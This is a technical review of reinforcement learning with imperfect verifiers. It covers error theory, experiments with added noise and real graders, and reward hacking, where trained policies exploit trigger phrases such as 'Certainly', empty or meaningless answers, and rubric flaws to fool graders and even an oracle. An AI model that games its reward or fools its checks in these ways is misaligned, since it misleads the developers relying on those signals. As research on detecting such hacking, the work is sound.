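To estimate the false negative rate (FNR) during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the rechecked share at about 10%. Suppose a rule accepts 450 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 55 of the 550 rejected answers and finds five correct. This suggests that the rule rejected about 50 correct answers. If the rule never accepts a wrong answer, there are about 500 correct answers in total and the FNR is about 10%. But if the small model also wrongly accepts five of the other 50 answers it rechecks, the estimate rises to about 18%, so a second verifier that is too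 lenient can make the correction misleading.

In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward version learned faster and remained stable with more noise. Gupta and Joshi report that, with added false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over an ordinary rule reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

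The theory would suggest only a small gain from correcting for errors in a good answer rule. The rule's J is already close to 1, and with random errors the average update points in the right direction even without a correction. Any benefit must come from faster progress within a fixed budget, a better balance against a KL penalty, or errors that are not purely random.

Others have used similar corrections with less reliable verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often a reward model is wrong and adjusts the advantages accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics, using error rates estimated from a labelled sample. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects the verdicts of a model that judges from the screen whether an agent has completed its task. The paper uses PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm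 from which GRPO developed.

All these methods assume that a verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that broke this assumption by using the model's own common mistakes as the reference answers. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. When a question has a wrong reference, the verifier rewards the same wrong answer every time, and an adjustment based on average rates does not distinguish that question from the others.

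### Errors the policy can trigger

The theory's most important assumption is that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. An exploitable false positive violates it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts a wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase when training starts, the overall FPR is about 6% and J is 0.84, so a developer who measured only J would expect training to go well.

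But wrong answers with the phrase earn an average reward of 1, while correct answers earn 0.9, so training favours using the phrase over being right. If half of the wrong answers come to use it, the FPR rises to 53% and J falls to 0.38. Once about 89% of them do, J is below zero. The policy itself caused this change, so the initial value of J could not predict the outcome.

Rad and colleagues' equation allows error rates to change, and it gives the direction of learning at any moment if the current rates are known. It does not predict how the policy's behaviour will change those rates. A theory that did would need to include how often the policy produces the phrase, how much more reward the phrase earns than an honest attempt, and how quickly the policy can learn to use it.

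Gupta and Joshi found that the theory of random errors has no counterpart for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit under GRPO. They call this the largest gap in the field. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published two months after their survey, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Using a phrase that fools the verifier could count as such a trait, so the framework may be a starting point. Developers still have no equivalent of the J condition for determining, before training, whether a particular exploitable error is safe to ignore.

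## Reinforcement learning experiments with deliberately added errors

In theory, random verifier errors slow learning but do not change its direction, provided that the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. To test this, researchers need to know exactly when the verifier is wrong, so they choose tasks with an exact check, such as arithmetic or short programs with tests, and corrupt the check's results in a known way during training. They then grade the trained model with the uncorrupted check. Any difference in scores between runs with and without added errors comes from those errors or from chance.

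### Random flips

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python tasks from MBPP and evaluated it on 90 others. Each task has three tests, and a program's reward is the share it passes. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed chance that every verdict for its group of 16 programs would flip. The table gives average scores late in training, over three to six runs per row. A score of 100 means every program passed every test, and the untrained model scored 48.7.

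| Chance of a flip | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 5% | 88.2 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% noise, the average loss is under one point, but the intervals are much wider than that. At 20%, the true loss could be almost three points. The intervals also don't account for variation from the choice of the 90 evaluation problems. The paper's title is stronger than its current text, in which Plesner and colleagues say the results do not establish a safe level of noise.

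Flipping a whole group does little harm because of how GRPO compares answers. When all the verdicts flip, every reward r becomes 1 − r. The group mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage A keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, the average update keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. At 40% it keeps 20%, and at 50% it is zero. The formula applies to a single update before clipping, so it explains why learning can continue but doesn't predict the model's final performance.

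Flipping verdicts for single programs was more harmful. The next table compares four ways of adding 10% noise, using scores from the last evaluation the runs shared.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All verdicts for the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's verdicts for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All verdicts for one program | 86.3 | 83.5 |
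| One test's verdict for one program | 85.2 | 86.4 |

The last three rows rest on one or two runs per model, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Late in training, many groups contain only correct programs. If all the rewards in such a group flip together, they are still equal and every advantage stays at zero. If each reward flips independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 does. When only one flips, that program gets an advantage of about −3.9, though it is no worse than the others. These advantages cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise to each update.

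This experiment is easier than real use in two ways. First, the flips are drawn again each time a prompt comes up, while a real verifier often repeats its mistake. Second, a program without a proper code block lost 0.25 points at every noise level, so even the noisiest runs had a reliable signal about format. Early answers often ran out of space before producing any code, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

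Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, in 25 runs. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier version of the paper as advising developers to put precision first. The current version explains that these runs can't support that advice, because a false-negative event failed the whole group and a false-positive event passed it. Either one alone made all the rewards equal and removed the training signal, so swapping the two rates left the signal about correctness unchanged.

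In a small check on science questions from GPQA, Qwen3 8B improved from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% group noise. Each setting had one run, and the six-point gain corresponds to only about 12 questions.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, so high recall alone did not make a judge good enough to train with.

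Other experiments with random flips suggest that tolerance for them depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, close to its 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. In the noise-corrected GRPO study, uncorrected random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs did not use clipping, and a short test that restored it recovered about six points.

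### Can more rollouts make up for a worse verifier?

A developer with a noisy verifier could improve it or use more compute for training. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two options on GSM8K in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They flipped "correct" verdicts at one rate and "wrong" verdicts at another, each from 0% to 50%, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers (*rollouts*) per prompt. They ran each of the 108 resulting configurations once on each of two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B.

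They conclude that extra rollouts cannot close the gap that noise opens, that false negatives hurt at every level, and that a moderate rate of false positives helps. To summarise the runs, they fitted a formula for final accuracy. For the larger model it is

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565 FPR + 0.577 FNR − 0.936 FPR² − 1.052 FNR² − 1.978 FPR × FNR + 0.0344 log₂(rollouts)

The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, that the two models' formulas predict relative to a perfect verifier.

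| Errors | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives only | +9 | −6 |
| 30% false negatives only | +8 | −2 |
| 30% of each | −1 | −17 |
| 50% false positives only | +5 | −14 |
| 50% false negatives only | +3 | −10 |
| 50% of each | −42 | −47 |

The fit does not support the claimed difference between the two kinds of error. For the larger model, false negatives alone bring almost the same gain as false positives alone, but for the smaller one, false positives do more damage. Mitsuhashi and colleagues based their conclusion on the formula's highest point, which has 30% false positives and no false negatives. This shows only that false negatives no longer help once false positives are at 30%. The larger model's formula depends almost entirely on the sum of the two error rates, which is 1 − J.

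The predicted gains are probably not real either. The researchers say measured accuracy fell when either error rate rose. If accuracy is nearly flat at low noise and drops steeply as J approaches zero, a quadratic curve fitted to it will bulge upwards in the middle. This explanation is hard to rule out with only one run per configuration.

The formula gives a gain of 3.4 points for each doubling of rollouts with the larger model and 6.2 with the smaller. Because it has no term combining noise with rollouts, it predicts the same gap between clean and noisy training at every rollout count, regardless of the data. The paper's appendix has more direct evidence that extra sampling can make up for a worse verifier. With both error rates at 30% and 64 rollouts, the larger model beat a clean run with four rollouts, and the smaller model did so even with both rates at 40%. However, this took up to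 16 times as many rollouts, and a clean verifier would benefit from extra rollouts too.

These results don't refute the theory that noise only slows learning, because that prediction concerns longer training without a KL penalty, and these runs made one pass through the data with a small penalty. In the appendix, noisier runs took more steps to reach a given accuracy, as the theory predicts.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

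In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by tying wrong verdicts to features of the output. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new problems at every training step, so the models could not memorise answers. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each of two models solved in one attempt after training.

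| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
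| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives usually delayed learning. A model that gets no reward when it uses a certain bracket stops using it and then learns normally. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Its false negative rate (FNR) started close to 100%, but both models found a way around it. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. But a model cannot avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, and it can learn nothing from those questions.

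Training *plateaued* when the errors were easy to exploit but compatible with doing the task. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, its false positive rate (FPR) rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. In the "Certainly" experiment, the models learned to open with that word but mostly still reasoned correctly. Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it could still find the answers but did so less reliably.

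Errors caused *collapse* when their trigger interfered with the task. The models wrote Python-like code, never ran it, and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word "python" into a normal solution. Qwen's success rate over 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0%.

### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that all outputs containing the trigger would have under the exact verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They trained OLMo 51 times, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs cover the main cases.

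| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common they were. The model stopped using "let me verify" and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier. With "Reason step by", which is part of the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

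A likely reason is that a correct answer already earns the full reward without the phrase, so a model that learns to solve the problem first gains nothing by adding it. A common phrase gets much more reinforcement before the model can learn to solve the problem.

The "reason step by" verifier would have passed an ordinary audit. It never rejected a correct answer, and its FPR started at about 13% because about 13% of outputs contained the phrase, so its J started at about 0.87. The random verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of only 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87% when trained with it.

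A lower initial FPR can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers within a tolerance and removed half of its range, so it accepted errors only on one side of the true value. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. Suppose the true answer is 100. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, a model that learns to answer in the middle of the range will be right. If it accepts 100 to 110, the middle is 105, so training pushes the model towards overestimating.

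The effect of an error also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But the tolerance error, which had only caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at almost every setting. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it little.

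Errors can also interact. When the verifier rejected responses in English and accepted responses containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word. The errors only delayed its learning, but OLMo collapsed.

Repeating the main runs with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same three patterns. But the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with triggers the researchers chose, and a real verifier's triggers may be harder for a policy to find.

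### Wrong reference answers

If a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards that wrong one, so J is negative on any question where the model sometimes gives the wrong reference answer.

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training only on wrong reference answers brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 of these "wrong" answers, which the model had written and a rule had rejected, and found that eight were correct. The rule had rejected some correct answers because the dataset listed only one of several valid answers, and others because they were written differently from an equivalent reference answer.

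To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, used a rule to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the cases the rule might miss. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of the judge's final verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. But if only 16.4% of the original answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unlucky, or some correct answers may remain in the data. If some do, truly wrong answers are more harmful than the results suggest.

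Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 9.0 points lower than clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems. It did no better than training that rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. When the references were random whole numbers, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

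Wrong answers lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more tolerant of noise, including the forward correction, did not consistently beat plain GRPO when 50% were wrong.

A model learns wrong answers especially easily when they come from the model itself. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, because it was already likely to give them. Its outputs also became shorter and less varied, so it had fewer chances to find the right answer.

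Zhu and Kang found similar losses with human mistakes. They corrected the errors in a set of 600 database-query tasks and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected version.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, seem to disagree. They replaced some of the reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reference answers replaced. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% or more were replaced.

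The two results are closer than they look. Zhu and Kang measured whether training with errors matched clean training, which is harder than keeping a gain over the untrained model. Rahman and colleagues also used a rule to decide which answers were wrong and did not recheck them. If 16.4% of those answers were correct too, replacing 70% of the references would make only about 59% of all references wrong.

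Their experiments on small datasets suggest another reason why training can work despite many wrong references. Training on just eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same stage. Replacing 70% of 2,048 references still leaves more than 600 correct ones. Much of the improvement seems to come from the model learning to use skills it already has, which takes few correct rewards.

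Llama lacked this advantage. It matched wrong references almost as quickly as correct ones, and even when its answers were right, its reasoning often did not support them. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. After both steps, it improved even with 70% of the references replaced. Without the extra text, neither kind of fine-tuning they tried produced a meaningful improvement at that noise level.

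### The dispute over random rewards

According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues also reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no consistent change.

Zhu and Kang's study does not settle this because they did not test random rewards. A wrong reference rewards the same mistake repeatedly, while random rewards favour no answer, so their finding undermines the claim about wrong references but not the one about random rewards.

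The gain appears real for that model and benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced it, but found that random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse. The paper attributes the difference to *contamination*, meaning that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training without a meaningful reward switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

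*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the main objection concerns the test problems. The paper's other evidence is stronger. Gupta and Joshi report that it found gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are and is too weak to provide a useful signal, which contradicts Shao and colleagues' explanation.

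Contamination cannot explain every gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens, which contain no problem the model could have memorized. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a mathematics instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, such as solving steps in order, which some random updates happen to strengthen.

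Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the standard chat format sharply lowers the untrained Qwen models' accuracy. Any training that gets a model used to the format will therefore appear to improve its mathematics.

The gains therefore probably have several causes, and contamination is particularly important on MATH-500. They largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Random rewards are also not a safe substitute for a verifier. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 8B's average score fell from 48.7 to 35.5 with 50% group flips, and results varied enormously between runs. Developers can guard against being misled by adding a run that rewards only the format and by testing on problems newer than the model.

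### What the error rate still decides

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, while the error rate determines the size of the loss within that kind. The experiments in this section are mostly consistent with that conclusion. Raising group flips from 20% to 40% turned a small loss into a large one, and adding more wrong references steadily lowered accuracy.

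The most important rate for an exploitable error is how often its trigger works. When "python" triggered a wrong acceptance every time, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. This fits the idea that a trigger competes with correct answers, because a correct answer always earned the reward and an unreliable trigger earned it less often.

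The evidence for the general conclusion is limited, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and the starting model often changed the outcome. The conclusion is also hard to apply in advance. Egashira and colleagues estimated the frequency and conditional advantage of their phrases from 9,216 outputs, all graded by an exact check. A developer without an exact check would need expert labels, and would first have to guess which features of an output might fool the verifier.

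## Reinforcement learning runs with real verifiers

In the experiments with added errors, researchers chose how the verifier would fail. To study a real verifier's errors, researchers train the same policy on the same tasks with two different verifiers and compare the results. These runs are expensive, and many researchers do only one per verifier. Differences of one or two points between single runs could be chance, though the collapses described below are much larger. Gupta and Joshi report that almost every training study in their survey used a Qwen model, that few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of verifiers for agents on long tasks.

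### Adding a model grader to an answer rule

*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares an answer rule with *hybrid* verifiers, in which a small model grader rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets. The table gives each run's best score. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond science questions.

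| Verifier during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Hugging Face rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the DeepSeek grader, which was not specially trained as a verifier, raised the average by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs, so the grader added roughly 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200 at $2 an hour. Training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap. However, more than a third of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

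The gain is surprisingly large, given that the share of correct answers accepted on DeepScaleR rose only from about 94% with the rule to about 97% with the grader. If the rule's errors were random, an improvement this small would barely change the speed of learning. But a rule tends to reject correct answers to the same questions every time, and the policy learns nothing from a question if the rule rejects every answer to it.

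Xu and colleagues measured this effect on 5,000 hard mathematics questions. Early in training, their rule rejected all eight answers to about 50% of the questions, while stronger model graders rejected all eight for only 35%. The rule's errors therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of the questions, many of which the policy had only just begun to solve.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader called TinyV on 159,000 labelled examples to recover these answers. Like the hybrid graders, it grades only the answers that the rule rejects. TinyV added just 6% to training time, probably because it outputs a verdict without reasoning first. A version that reasoned was too slow to be practical.

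TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that of a mathematics version of the model from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The table lists it separately from the other three.

| Policy and verifier | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three |
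|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule and TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Xu and colleagues also chose training questions on which the rule was known to reject correct answers, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary dataset. On the other hand, they graded the three standard benchmarks with the same rule they used in training. A policy trained with that rule alone has learned to write answers the rule accepts, which may hide some of TinyV's benefit.

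With Qwen2.5-7B and the same rule, a policy trained on 5,000 questions chosen for their easily checked answers scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% for the policy trained on harder-to-check questions. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training only on tasks that suit a cheap verifier can lower performance.

More accurate graders have not reliably produced better policies. In the audit, general-verifier recovered far more of the correct answers missed by the rule than the untrained DeepSeek grader did, yet policies trained with the two graders averaged 57.0 and 57.3. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward instead improved results by only 0.8 points.

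### When the policy learns to fool the grader

To make R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the researchers fine-tuned the same DeepSeek grader on about 20,000 of its own responses whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The fine-tuned version did better than the original in the audit, but the policy learned to exploit it on all three datasets.

To detect reward hacking, the researchers had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the training verifier and GPT-4o gave similar rewards until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, and GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long meaningless text. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The results table understates the damage because it reports each run's best checkpoint, and a developer who kept the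 last one would have had a worse model.

The discriminative grader xVerify-3B did not have this problem. In a run on DeepScaleR, its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7 by step 550. It had also rejected almost all the bogus answers in the earlier audit.

A single clean run is still weak evidence that a grader is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on MATH with another model grader, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who tried that grader once would have had an even chance of seeing no collapse.

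Reward hacking also requires the policy to find the grader's weakness. General-verifier and the untrained DeepSeek grader both accepted many bogus answers in the audit, but the 7-billion-parameter policy did not exploit either. The researchers suggest that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the DeepSeek grader. If so, a grader that is safe for a small policy may fail with a larger one.

A policy can also learn to hack from the generated data used before reinforcement learning. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers fine-tuned six models on solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two models, both Qwen, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without that fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance levelled off. The study tested too few models to show that the data made hacking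 more common, but the models that hacked did worse if they had been fine-tuned on it.

### Training on leaky unit tests

Wrong acceptances by unit tests have been less harmful in training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP in two sets of five runs, with 400 steps per run. One set used the original tests, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+ instead. Everything else was the same.

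The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the policies trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better on 292 held-out tasks. The 95% upper bound on this advantage was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang set before the experiment.

That margin is wide for these tasks, where training improved the policies by only about two points. If the true difference were 0.75 points, training with the weaker tests would have missed about a third of the possible gain. The comparison also doesn't show what perfect tests would achieve, because the extra tests rejected some correct programs.

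The policy showed no sign of learning to exploit the weak tests. Wrong acceptances were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Two other small models gave similar results, and wrong acceptances did not increase in runs of 800 steps either, though the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B could easily have missed a small rise.

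The advantage formula helps explain this. When a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that both pass, they get the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training rewarded only wrong programs. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually useless on the next task, whereas an empty answer that a model grader wrongly accepts can work on every question.

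Zhang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger models may still find general ways to pass weak tests. The result also doesn't cover environments where an agent can change the tests.

### Process reward models as the reward

A process reward model can give a training signal even when every final answer is wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested one in *VeriGate* by multiplying its step scores into a single reward for each solution. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with this reward and with an answer rule.

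They also tried using the process reward model only on questions where the rule rejected every answer. Their full method, VeriGate, does this too, but rewards each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Reward | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rule | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
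| Process reward model | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Rule, with process reward model as a fallback | 71.0% | 39.6% | – | – |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

The process reward model badly damaged the smaller policy but made almost no difference to the larger one. This is only weak evidence that larger policies are safer, because it comes from two sizes. Using the process reward model as a fallback avoided the damage, because the rule decided the reward whenever it accepted at least one answer.

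The paper reports that VeriGate improves average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. These figures are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks, some with very low starting scores. The average score rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger.

A second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, revealed the hacking. On hard questions, solutions from the policy trained on the first model's scores received an average of 0.51 from that model but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 from the first model and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time, so the higher score from the first model did not reflect more correct answers. The hacked solutions were neatly laid out step by step but contained basic reasoning errors.

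Math-Shepherd is the weaker of the two process reward models, but it did less harm as the sole reward. The smaller policy scored 36.2% on MATH-500 after training with Math-Shepherd and 14.2% after training with the stronger model. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the solutions, which suggests that the policy had learned a style that the reward favored.

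### Rubric graders: wrong verdicts and bad rubrics

A policy trained with a rubric grader can exploit both faults in the rubric and the grader's errors in applying it, and a better grader fixes only those errors.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study of weak and strong graders in medical tasks. Its researchers checked each grader's verdicts against those of a panel of stronger models. During training with a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

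The researchers looked for faults in the rubric by having model judges compare responses without seeing it. These judges preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, even when a strong grader supplied the reward. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy the rubric in ways that made its answers worse overall. Model judges have their own biases, so expert verdicts would be stronger evidence.

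Results also depend on how developers write the rubric. In another study in the survey, policies trained on rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. In a third study, leaving criteria out of a rubric lowered performance gradually, while reversing their meaning reduced the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Gupta and Joshi compare the incomplete rubric to a verifier with a small positive J and the reversed one to a verifier with a negative J.

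Without an exact check, researchers can also miss reward hacking when they evaluate the policy. One team trained policies with graders that reasoned before giving a verdict, and used a stronger model as the oracle to evaluate them. The policies' outputs fooled the oracle too, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Hacking was easier to detect when the graders did not reason, because those policies fooled the graders but not the oracle.

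Short trials can also miss the problem. When researchers deliberately gave rubric graders one of eight biases, policies exploited six of them, but only after 68 to 478 steps, so a 60-step trial would have shown no exploitation.

### Majority voting among the policy's own answers

Majority voting is the cheapest option because it doesn't need reference answers or a second model. The policy answers a question several times, a program finds the most common answer, and every response that gives this answer earns the reward. The method works only when a program can tell whether two answers match.

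Rewarding answers that match the majority can work for a while even if the majority is often wrong. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority and correctly get no reward.

That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers, of which two are the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 13 are wrong and all different. Majority voting rewards the two matching answers and rejects the rest. It gives the right reward to 13 of the 16 answers, or 81%, even though the only answer it reinforces is wrong.

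The method has produced large gains on small sets of questions, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2. But Gupta and Joshi warn that the model's earlier training data may have included the AIME 2024 problems, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

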